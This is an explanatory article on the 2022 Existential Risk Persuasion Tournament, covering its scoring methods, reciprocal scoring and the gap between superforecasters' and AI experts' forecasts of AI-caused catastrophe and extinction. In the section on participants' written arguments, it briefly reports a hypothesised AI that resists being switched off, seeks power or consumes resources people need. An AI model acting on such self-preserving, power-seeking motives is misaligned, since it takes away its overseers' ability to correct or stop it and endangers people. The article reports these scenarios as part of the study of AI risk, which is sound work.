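# The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the disagreement over AI risk forecasts

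## How the tournament was set up

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting contest about threats to humanity's survival, from June to October 2022. The economist Ezra Karger runs FRI with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock. FRI paid 169 people to estimate how likely artificial intelligence, nuclear war, disease and other causes were to kill a large part of humanity by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and to try to persuade one another. About half were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier contests. The rest were experts on the threats. By the end, the two groups disagreed most about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%.

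Nobody can check either number for decades, so the XPT is a test case for whether forecasting skill, or pooling many people's forecasts, can settle what AI will do over so long a time.

The idea dates from the summer of 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, and other writers were widely quoting its table of Ord's personal estimates of the risk from each threat. A number of people were also saying they had seen COVID-19 coming. Karger recalls in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that Karger and Tetlock looked for a systematic survey of what many people thought about all these risks together, could not find one, and applied for a grant to run it themselves.

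### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting tournament puts the same questions to many people and asks each of them for probabilities. The organisers word every question so that it will later resolve, meaning that it will have a known outcome, and then score each forecast against that outcome. They usually use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecaster's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

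Suppose Maya gives an 80% chance that a prime minister will leave office by December, and Tom gives 60%. If the prime minister leaves by then, Maya scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and Tom scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If the prime minister stays, Maya scores 0.8² = 0.64 and Tom scores 0.6² = 0.36. Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also encourages forecasters to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but reports p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

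Scoring forecasts against outcomes works poorly for rare events. If AI has not caused extinction by 2100, someone who had said 0.38% would score about 0.00001, and someone who had said 3% would score 0.0009. Both scores are excellent, and the difference is too small to show who judged the risk better. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post on the XPT's results, similarly argues that survival would be weak evidence for either side. If AI did cause extinction, nobody would be alive to score the forecasts.

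### Where superforecasters come from

Superforecasters emerged from a contest run in the early 2010s by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Contestants forecast world events over the coming months, such as tensions in the East China Sea or changes of leader in Russia and Zimbabwe. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), its best methods for combining many people's forecasts were on the right side of 50/50 on 86.2% of daily forecasts. They did 60% better than the simple average of a control group whose members worked alone and without training, and 40% better than rival teams.

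Some individuals in the project were far more accurate than others, and the researchers called the best of them superforecasters. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the project, estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell a consistently good forecaster from a lucky one. The participants needed nine months to build a long enough record.

Superforecasters had earned their title in a demanding test, but its questions resolved within a year or so. Karger told 80,000 Hours that most research on how to forecast well relies on questions where the true probability is between 20% and 80%. The XPT asked superforecasters about events up to 78 years away, to which many of them gave a probability below 1%.

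### Forecasting what nobody can score in time

A prize for accuracy motivates people only if they expect to collect it, so a small bonus payable in 2100 would lead few forecasters to work harder. Until their forecasts can be scored, forecasters also get no feedback, and no one can tell which of them are good at the task.

Three months before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Forecasts about next year can be scored rigorously but may have little to do with extinction, while forecasts about 2100 bear directly on it but cannot yet be scored. They proposed asking forecasters short-run questions about possible early signs of a long-run risk and scoring the answers in the ordinary way. For each long-run question, forecasters would also predict what other forecasters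 would say, and the organisers could score those predictions within days.

They called this second kind of measure a silver standard, and said that people should trust it only where it held up when checked against objective results. They did not promise foresight as far as 2100. They argued that the project would be worth the money even if it brought only modest gains in knowledge, reaching just one to five years ahead.

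### Who took part

*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger et al., 2023), the full report on the tournament, covers 169 forecasters, made up of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reverses those two totals in *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its online series about the findings, and the error has spread. Of the 80 experts, 32 specialised in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear risks and 9 in climate. The other 15 were generalists who studied existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or to its long-term prospects. FRI also surveyed members of the public on similar questions, separately from the tournament.

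To find experts, FRI wrote to organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and academic and corporate research laboratories. It also advertised on blogs and Twitter and asked its contacts to spread the word. FRI issued the public call in spring 2022 under the working title Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament. It asked participants for at least three hours a week over 12 to 16 weeks and offered them between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. About 500 people applied. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled any disagreements that remained after discussion. AI experts got the most places because AI had the most questions.

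The resulting group included established AI researchers from leading laboratories, but also graduate students in synthetic biology and think-tank staff. In a survey of the participants, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, against 11% of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people in it regard AI as one of the gravest dangers.

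These percentages cover all 80 experts. They show that the group was far from a random sample, but not how many of the 32 AI specialists came from that movement. Karger calls the group a "convenience sample" of people who were willing to spend four months on the subject, and the median of such a sample is a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believed in 2022. People disagree about how much this should count against the experts' forecasts.

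### The questions

Everyone had to answer the core questions about the chance that each threat would cause a catastrophe or extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each participant also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, and could answer more. The shorter-run questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. Two were how much developers would have spent on the largest single AI experiment by a given date, and when an AI system would have written three *New York Times* bestsellers.

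Sources differ on the number of questions. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted by Astral Codex Ten, mentions 59, of which the organisers assigned each person at least 15. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172, presumably because it counts each date and each part of a question separately.

The tournament spread participants over so many questions that too few answered the same short-run ones both early and late for FRI to measure whether opinion on them converged. Karger considers this a flaw in the project. McCluskey would have preferred to drop most of the questions and argue about a few points central to the larger disagreement, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

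FRI spent about six months on definitions. Earlier writing on AI risk had used the phrase for anything from public annoyance to the end of the species, and people who have different events in mind cannot usefully compare their probabilities. The XPT used two thresholds:

- A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. With the population of 2022 that means about 800 million deaths.
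- Extinction means either that nobody is left or that the population has fallen below 5,000. A few survivors on a remote island would not change the answer.

Both thresholds are high. According to Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history would meet even the lower one. The Black Death and the Mongol conquests may each have killed about a fifth of the world's people, but over decades. Both definitions also depend entirely on the number of deaths, so if an AI system seized control of every government but left most people alive, that would count as neither, although many people who worry about AI would call it a disaster. The XPT's figures for AI therefore leave out part of what people mean by AI risk.

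### Four stages

In the first stage, participants worked alone and could not see anyone else's forecasts. For the second stage, FRI put superforecasters and experts on separate teams, mixing AI, nuclear, climate and biological specialists together on the expert teams. Teammates discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.

The two groups first met in the third stage, when FRI merged the teams so that each included both superforecasters and experts. Everyone was then asked to update their forecasts again. In the fourth stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

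At every stage, participants had to explain their forecasts, and by the end they had written more than five million words. They argued in writing on an online platform, and nobody kept track of all 169 participants. McCluskey was aware of only a small fraction of them.

The experts' reasoning did not reach the superforecasters until the third stage, so researchers can separate the effect of talking to like-minded people from the effect of hearing from the other side. The delay also gave each group time to settle into a common position before it heard from the other. By the third stage, many participants had dropped out or lost energy, which complicates any comparison between early and late forecasts.

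### What the prizes rewarded

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held back part of its grant to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for forecasts on the short-run questions, using a proper scoring rule. It also rewarded persuasion. According to FRI, this reward was meant to encourage only explanations that made other participants' forecasts more accurate.

The long-run questions on existential risk worked differently. Each participant gave three answers to each of them:

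1. their own probability, with no money attached;
2. a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, with a reward for coming close;
3. a prediction of what the experts in that field would say, again with a reward for coming close.

The published results rest mainly on the first answer, so nobody stood to gain or lose money on the 0.38% and 3% forecasts. Karger defends this on the grounds that earlier surveys of experts on these risks didn't pay for accuracy either, which makes the new numbers comparable with the old. Astral Codex Ten adds that at some point one has to trust reasonable people with good records to say what they think. That seems fair, but the financial incentives that had originally set superforecasters apart did not apply to the XPT's best-known figures.

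### How reciprocal scoring works

Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting other forecasters' forecasts. In an invented example, the question is how likely a pandemic is to kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100.

1. Maya and Tom, both superforecasters, each write down what they believe. Maya says 2%.
2. Without seeing any expert's forecast, each predicts the median answer of the experts on disease. Maya says 5% and Tom says 10%.
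3. The organisers collect the forecasts of five experts: 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 30%. The median is 6%.
4. They square the distance of each prediction from that median. Maya missed by one percentage point, for a penalty of 1. Tom missed by four, for a penalty of 16. Maya earns the larger prize.

All of this can happen within a day, and what pandemics actually do before 2100 plays no part in it.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) argue in *Reciprocal Scoring* that a contest in predicting other people's forecasts can bring out honest views about the world, depending on whom the forecasters have to predict. In John Maynard Keynes's beauty contest, newspaper readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick, so they stop caring which face is prettiest. In the basic version of reciprocal scoring, the organisers recruit only forecasters with strong records and split them into two separate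 teams. Each person submits a single number, which earns more the closer it is to the other team's median. A forecaster therefore has to predict what able and careful people will conclude from the available facts, and the best way to do that is to study the facts carefully herself and report what she concludes.

The paper applies this reasoning to an example in which three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. With no effort they would answer zero, with a quick search 100 million, and with serious modelling 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same number. Everyone answering zero is therefore a stable outcome, since anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize, and the same holds for everyone answering 100 million. Now suppose that one of the three always does the serious work, that the other two know this, and that all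 of them expect serious work to lead to the same number. The other two must then do the serious work to match her answer, so everyone answering 500 million is the only stable outcome.

A more formal version reaches the same result. Each forecaster receives a noisy signal s about the true value θ, and more effort makes the signal less noisy. She then submits a forecast f. Her losses are α(f − θ)² for missing the truth, which she cares about a little for its own sake, plus π(f − m)² for missing m, the average forecast of the others, plus the cost of her effort. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she expects θ to be and what she expects m to be:

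f = (α·E[θ | s] + π·E[m | s]) / (α + π)

If everyone's signals are unbiased and everyone else reports honestly, her best guess for both quantities is s, so she reports s. A larger prize π gives her more reason to work for a better signal.

The proof depends on the other forecasters being unbiased. Someone who thinks they are biased in one direction expects m to differ from θ, and the prize then rewards her for including that bias in her prediction. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but argue that there is little reason to expect bias in a tournament of people with strong records. That argument does not apply to the XPT, where a superforecaster who considered AI experts alarmist would have had reason to predict a high number for them while believing a low one. Karger concedes in the 80,000 Hours interview that someone predicting a random New Yorker's view of a complex topic may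 do best to say 50%, whatever the truth. It therefore mattered that the XPT asked for people's own beliefs separately, because its paid predictions are better evidence of how well each side understood the other than of how large the risk is.

Karger and colleagues list three further ways in which the method can fail. A forecaster may keep useful private information out of her answer because she expects the other team to lack it. Large teams reduce that temptation, because if each of 50 opponents has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. People may also be lazy, which organisers can discourage by making everyone contribute visibly to the team's discussion. Friends on opposite teams may agree on their answers in advance, so organisers should keep team membership secret.

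### The evidence for it before 2022

The main test took place in June 2021. Karger and colleagues recruited members of the public online and, after excluding careless or incoherent answers, were left with 1,284 people. Each person answered ten forecasting questions about the world on 30 June, less than four weeks away, on topics including COVID-19 cases, the weather, share prices and the price of oil. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. People in the first group could win $100 for accuracy against the real outcomes, and those in the second could win $100 for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The control group had only a lottery, in which accuracy made no difference. Seventeen superforecasters answered the same questions.

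The table gives each group's median error on a standardised scale, where a more negative number means greater accuracy. The main measure uses each person's central estimate, and the second measure uses the whole range of values that each person thought plausible.

| Group | Main measure | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no reward for accuracy | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
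| Scoring against real outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against reality on the main measure (p = 0.40) and slightly worse on the second (p = 0.03). It clearly beat the control group on both. People in the two rewarded groups spent similar time on the task, a little over 40 minutes, and consulted similar numbers of sources.

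In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how many Americans COVID-19 would kill under each of eleven policies and two combinations of policies. The teams converged on a ranking of the policies that still looked sound to the researchers in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the country did not adopt, so this study has no score to compare with the first study's.

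The 2021 experiment is good evidence that people will put in honest effort when their reward depends on matching able forecasters. It is much weaker evidence that they will do so on questions about 2100. Participants in the experiment could look up last week's case numbers or oil price, and they had good reason to think that the superforecasters would be close to the truth. There was no such record for AI extinction, and whether superforecasters were the right people to match was one of the things in dispute.

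## What the two groups predicted about AI

Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, gives the final median forecasts. "AI experts" here means the AI specialists, not the other experts who took part.

| AI causes | Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (over 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
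| | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The size of the disagreement depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or in percentage points. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2030 is one in 5,000, which is 200 times the superforecasters' one in a million. For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is only about 8 times as high, but the gap has grown from about 0.02 percentage points to 2.6. Karger told 80,000 Hours that ratios matter more to someone multiplying the probability of a disaster by the damage it would do, since a probability ten times as high makes the expected damage ten times as large. Percentage points matter more to someone trying to keep a risk below a fixed level, such as 5%.

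The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 is 18% of their median for an AI catastrophe by that date, and the AI experts' is 25%. Dividing one median by another is a rough method, but it suggests that the groups had fairly similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to lead to extinction. They differed more over whether the catastrophe would happen.

### AI compared with other risks

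The experts were more worried than the superforecasters about most threats. The table shows the median forecasts for extinction by 2100. The expert column covers specialists in each threat, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Cause of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in percentage points | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 8 |
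| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.5% | 0.4 | 7 |
| Natural causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0 | 1 |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |

Of the individual threats, AI produced the widest gap in percentage points between the two groups, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also notes. The ratio between their forecasts was nearly as large for nuclear extinction as for AI extinction. AI stands out more clearly in the forecasts of catastrophe. The experts as a whole put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, a little over twice the superforecasters' 9%. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, between five and six times the superforecasters' 2.13%.

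On biological risks, the superforecasters gave a 1.8% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.012% chance of extinction. FRI asked about these outcomes only in a survey after the tournament because its funders worried that discussing engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas. On a tournament question about natural pandemics, which have centuries of records, Astral Codex Ten reports that the experts gave 8% and the superforecasters 4%. The agreement on asteroids and similar dangers also suggests that the experts did not simply inflate every small probability, and that the two groups disagreed on events with no past record to count.

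The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. Astral Codex Ten's explanation is that an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors. Although their forecasts of AI risk were low, the superforecasters, like the experts, gave AI the largest share when FRI asked how to spend a little extra money on reducing these risks.

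### The spread within each group

Individual forecasts varied widely. In the first stage, one superforecaster gave a 21.9% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2030, and at every stage at least one gave exactly zero. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers was 2.6 percentage points, although their median was 0.0001%. Molly Hickman, who analysed the data for FRI, supplied these figures to a reader of the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* and warned that the standard deviation is a little misleading for such a lopsided set of answers. A few very high forecasts can account for most of the standard deviation.

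The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. The five who were best at predicting other people's forecasts had a median forecast of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, lower than the superforecasters' median.

Because the groups were small, the medians also depend on who answers. Most participants filled in a survey after the tournament. Among the 78 superforecasters who did, the median tournament forecast for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, compared with the headline 0.38%. Among the 21 AI experts who did, it was 2%, compared with 3%. The ratio between the groups hardly changes, but neither headline number is reliable to two digits.

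FRI's separate survey of the public gives another reason for caution. Several hundred people recruited online gave a median of 2% for AI extinction by 2100, which is between the two groups' forecasts. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten events with known probabilities, many of them very low, and asked again. Their median dropped to one in 30 million. When FRI took the least likely events off the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number, so the second answer may be no better than the first. Karger said in 2024 that FRI had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts. They are more used to probabilities, so their answers would presumably change less, but how much less is unknown.

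### How far the medians moved

During the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, according to figures Karger gave 80,000 Hours. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6.

The experts' median fell from 12 times the superforecasters' to 8 times. All of the narrowing came from the experts, who halved their estimate, while the superforecasters moved away from them. The change is statistically significant (p < 0.05) if the forecasts are treated as independent of each other, but Karger doubts that they were and puts little weight on the result. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that "neither side materially moved the other's views". That is a fair description of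 the ratio, but the halving matters to anyone who uses the experts' estimate.

### When advanced AI would arrive

The experts might have given higher risk estimates because they expected advanced AI sooner, or because they expected it to be more dangerous once it existed. FRI asked in several ways when advanced AI would arrive.

One question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do. To avoid arguments over the definition, FRI asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median forecast was 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but only five of them answered.

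Another question asked when a single AI system would meet four conditions:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play

The superforecasters' median date was 2060, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Nine AI experts gave 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2100. The superforecasters expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050 and the experts expected this by 2038, a similar gap. Their forecasts for three standard tests of AI ability in 2030 hardly differed.

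The superforecasters' forecasts of dates converged during the tournament. Their standard deviation fell by 38% on the four-part question and by 42% on the Bostrom question. Among the AI experts, it rose by 35% and 207% respectively, but only nine and five experts answered, so one participant's change of mind could produce a rise like that.

Karger considers economic growth one of the sharpest disagreements outside the risk questions. The superforecasters gave a 2.75% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100, while the AI experts gave 25%. But the 25% is weak evidence of a large disagreement because it comes from five people, and most of the gap disappeared when FRI put the same question to 23 AI experts after the tournament. Their median was 5%, against 3% for the superforecasters.

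The participants' answers on timing also conflict with one another. In the survey, FRI defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world as much. The superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although their median for Bostrom's AGI had been about 21% by 2050. They put the chance of growth above 15% at 3.8% by 2070 but 3% by 2100. No single person could consistently believe both, because growth that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

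FRI also fed the superforecasters' tournament answers on computing costs, spending and efficiency into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when developers will be able to afford the computing power for an AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution. The model gave about a 35% chance that they will be able to by 2070. It has other inputs that the superforecasters did not endorse, so 35% isn't their forecast, but it is far above 3.8%. Many participants either had no settled view of the timing or read the definitions very differently.

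### How much of the gap timing can explain

In the survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, FRI asked participants to estimate the chance of human extinction if AGI arrived by 2070. It repeated the question for "transformative AI", which it defined as growth above 15% in a year. The first row of the table gives the same participants' tournament forecasts.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters (78) | AI experts (21 to 23) |
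|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| Extinction by 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction by 2200, if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Chance of transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |

When FRI told both groups to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, the experts' median forecast was 6 times the superforecasters', down from 9 times without that assumption. A gap remained, so the groups disagreed about more than whether AGI would arrive by then.

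A person's overall estimate should be the sum of two parts. Writing A for the arrival of AGI by 2070 and E for extinction by 2100,

P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

For the superforecasters, the first part is 13% × 1% = 0.13%. Their total is 0.225%, so the remaining 0.095% covers futures in which AGI comes later or not at all. For the AI experts, the first part is 20% × 6% = 1.2%, and the remainder is 0.8%.

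If the superforecasters adopted the experts' 20% chance of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate would rise from 0.225% to about 0.29%. If they instead kept their own 13% but accepted the experts' 6% chance of extinction after AGI, it would rise to about 0.88%. The experts' view of the timing raises the first part by a factor of about 1.5, and their view of the danger raises it by a factor of 6. On a logarithmic scale, the natural one for comparing factors, timing explains about a fifth of the difference. These results are approximate because medians do not fit the formula exactly.

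Timing looks more important if one assumes transformative AI instead. The ratio then drops from 9 to 3, which closes about half the gap on the same scale. However, explosive growth is partly an effect of AI, so assuming it means assuming something about what AI does as well as when it arrives.

When FRI moved the deadline from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate rose from 1% to 3%, while the experts' rose only from 6% to 7%. Compared with the experts, the superforecasters apparently expected more of the danger to come long after AGI first appeared.

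The survey is weaker evidence than the tournament. FRI paid nothing for accuracy, participants answered without their teams, and OpenAI released ChatGPT partway through. The question also asked about human extinction without specifying AI as the cause or including the 5,000-person threshold. Hadshar treats the answers as forecasts of AI extinction. If the question is taken literally, though, they should be compared with the tournament medians for extinction from all causes, which were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of every kind. The survey medians, which assume AGI by 2070, were the same. On that reading, assuming AGI made no visible difference, and AGI timing would explain even less of the disagreement.

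Astral Codex Ten also concludes that the main dispute was over whether AGI would cause a catastrophe, since most participants expected AGI by 2100. It is less clear how capable each group expected AI to become. FRI did not ask about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and two people who both predict AGI by 2070 may expect it to have very different capabilities. McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact came from different views of how powerful it would be this century.

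### The arguments they wrote down

Each team summarised its members' reasons, and FRI staff condensed the summaries. The two sides in these documents are people with higher forecasts and people with lower forecasts, and they do not correspond exactly to the experts and superforecasters.

People with low forecasts stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone and how little an AI would gain from hunting down remote groups. One team pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara. Uncontacted tribes alone may number about ten thousand, twice the threshold for extinction. People with high forecasts listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, tiny self-copying machines and attacks on supply chains as possible means. They added that an AI able to improve itself might invent methods nobody has thought of, and that it would need to succeed only once.

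The point about remote populations is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe, as both groups did. But it cannot explain much of the gap between the groups. The AI experts' median probability that AI would kill a tenth of humanity was already more than five times the superforecasters', and the survival of remote populations has no bearing on that forecast.

**Motives.** The less worried group saw no reason for an AI to bear humans ill will, and some thought it would look for resources in space, where they are far more plentiful. The more worried group replied that an AI could be dangerous without malice. In pursuing some goal, it might act against people to stop them from switching it off, or use up resources they need to live. One team imagined an AI removing oxygen from the atmosphere to prevent metal from corroding. Others suggested that rival AI systems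 might fight over resources and kill people in the process.

**Human response.** The less worried group expected people to notice the danger and deal with it. They thought governments would regulate AI, militaries would not give it control of nuclear weapons, and AI safety research would grow, perhaps with AI's help. The more worried group thought that people would hand over important systems to AI because it was efficient, that companies would put profit first, and that safety research was already falling behind. They also thought developers might get only a few chances to correct their mistakes if AI improved very suddenly.

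They also argued about the pace of progress. Optimists about safety tended to doubt that developers could keep improving AI just by adding computing power and data, and noted that earlier predictions of AGI had failed. Their opponents pointed to recent systems that had arrived sooner than forecasters expected. But Karger, looking back, thought that both groups expected impressive progress, and that the real disagreement was over whether it would be dangerous and whether regulation would follow.

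## The case for giving the superforecasters more weight

Someone who cannot tell from the arguments alone how dangerous AI is may decide to trust the group with the better forecasting record. This gives the superforecasters an initial advantage, because they had to forecast well to earn their title and the experts did not. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Karger for 80,000 Hours, began with this view but felt drawn towards the experts after learning that the superforecasters' numbers were lower than some of Rodriguez's own. Rodriguez was rightly suspicious of this change, since choosing whom to trust after seeing their answers defeats the purpose of relying on a record.

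### Base rates and long chains of argument

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and adjust it for whatever is different this time. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the method with the XPT's question on natural pandemics. Past centuries suggest a chance of about 20% by 2100. Medicine is better now than in most of those centuries, so a lower figure makes sense, and both groups gave one.

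AI has never killed a large part of humanity, so sceptics took their base rates from elsewhere. McCluskey, whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes, found that many superforecasters suspected the recent progress was a repeat of the hype that had led to earlier disappointments. For the past 75 years, AI would have seemed about 30 years away to someone who followed it through the headlines. Sceptics also recalled that the internet had done less for economic growth than people predicted, and inferred that those who forecast the biggest effects from a new technology are usually wrong. McCluskey disagreed, but could not get them to look closely enough at the recent progress to understand his reasons.

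A history of technologies arriving late is a good reason to expect AGI to arrive late, but it does little to support the superforecasters' 0.38% forecast, since most of them expected AGI by 2100. The internet is a more relevant comparison, though a distant one, because it is evidence about what happens after a technology arrives.

People who side with the superforecasters also distrust any argument that needs many things to go a certain way. An estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which Hadshar lists beside the XPT's, shows why. Carlsmith gave these probabilities for the period up to 2070:

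- 65% that people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems advanced enough to pose the danger
- 80% that they will have strong incentives to build and use them
- 40% that systems which never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems which do but still look attractive to use
- 65% that some of the systems in use will then seek power and do enormous damage, such as a trillion dollars' worth

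Multiplying the four probabilities, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65, gives about 14%. A sceptic who halves each one gets 0.8%, which is sixteen times lower. Moderate doubts about each step can therefore produce a larger gap than the one between the XPT's two groups.

The same arithmetic can also make the risk look too low. The probability of each step has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened, and a forecaster who forgets this will multiply numbers that are too small. The product covers only one route to disaster, so it leaves out the risk from any others.

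Tetlock has defended practised forecasters on more general grounds. The statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues had called superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that forecasting contests cannot measure the risk of rare, extreme events. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that a policy of always playing safe gives a veto to anyone who can "conjure up a worst-case story", whether about genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Somebody has to decide which of these stories to dismiss, and that takes a judgment of probability, even from people who deny making one. It is therefore better to make the judgment openly and try to improve it. This is a good reason to ask superforecasters about AI, but it doesn't establish how much to trust their answers.

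### Why people become experts on AI risk

People who think a danger is serious have more reason to become experts on it. Suppose that 1,000 graduates read about AI, and afterwards 900 of them put the risk of extinction at 0.5% and 100 put it at 10%. If one in a hundred of the first group and half of the second go on to work on AI risk, the field gains 9 people who say 0.5% and 50 who say 10%. The median estimate among them is 10%, even though they have learned nothing more about the risk since that first reading.

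Work and friendships can then make an expert reluctant to revise the estimate. An expert who came to think the risk negligible might lose the point of a career, and perhaps some funding and friends. A superforecaster who changed their mind about AI would lose much less. The XPT's experts also overlapped heavily with effective altruism, and counting people who rely on the same authors as independent judges overstates what they know. Karger told 80,000 Hours about arguments in which an expert based a forecast on Ord's book and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

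A field that attracts people who are already worried would have a high median forecast whether or not the danger was real, so the median alone is weak evidence. The experts could still be right, since the 100 worried graduates may have been the ones who read most carefully. The argument also applies better to people who went into AI safety than to those who went into AI to build it, because worry about AI might well have kept some people from building it.

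Self-selection also affected who joined the tournament. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters turned FRI down because they thought the experts were wrong and did not expect to enjoy the exercise. If these cases are typical, the XPT lost people from both extremes, and the true gap between the two groups is wider than the published one. Karger worries less about the missing experts, because the XPT's expert figures resemble those from earlier surveys. However, those surveys also sampled people who had chosen to study these dangers, so the resemblance doesn't rule out a bias shared by the whole field.

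### The record against specialists

The case would be much stronger if superforecasters had regularly beaten specialists on the specialists' own subjects. Few researchers have run that contest.

Some of the low opinion of experts goes back to Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary, famous pundits predicted no better than a "dart-throwing chimp" and did worse than ordinary people who followed the news. Nobody had identified superforecasters by then, so the book cannot show how they compare with specialists.

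The IARPA contest is more relevant. According to Tetlock and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project's average Brier scores over four years and more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower (lower is better) than those of the groups it competed with. Those groups included a control group, rival research teams and a prediction market for intelligence analysts with access to classified information. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast.

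In November 2013 David Ignatius wrote in *The Washington Post* that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst who could read intercepts and other secret data. Many people have since repeated this as a finding that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%.

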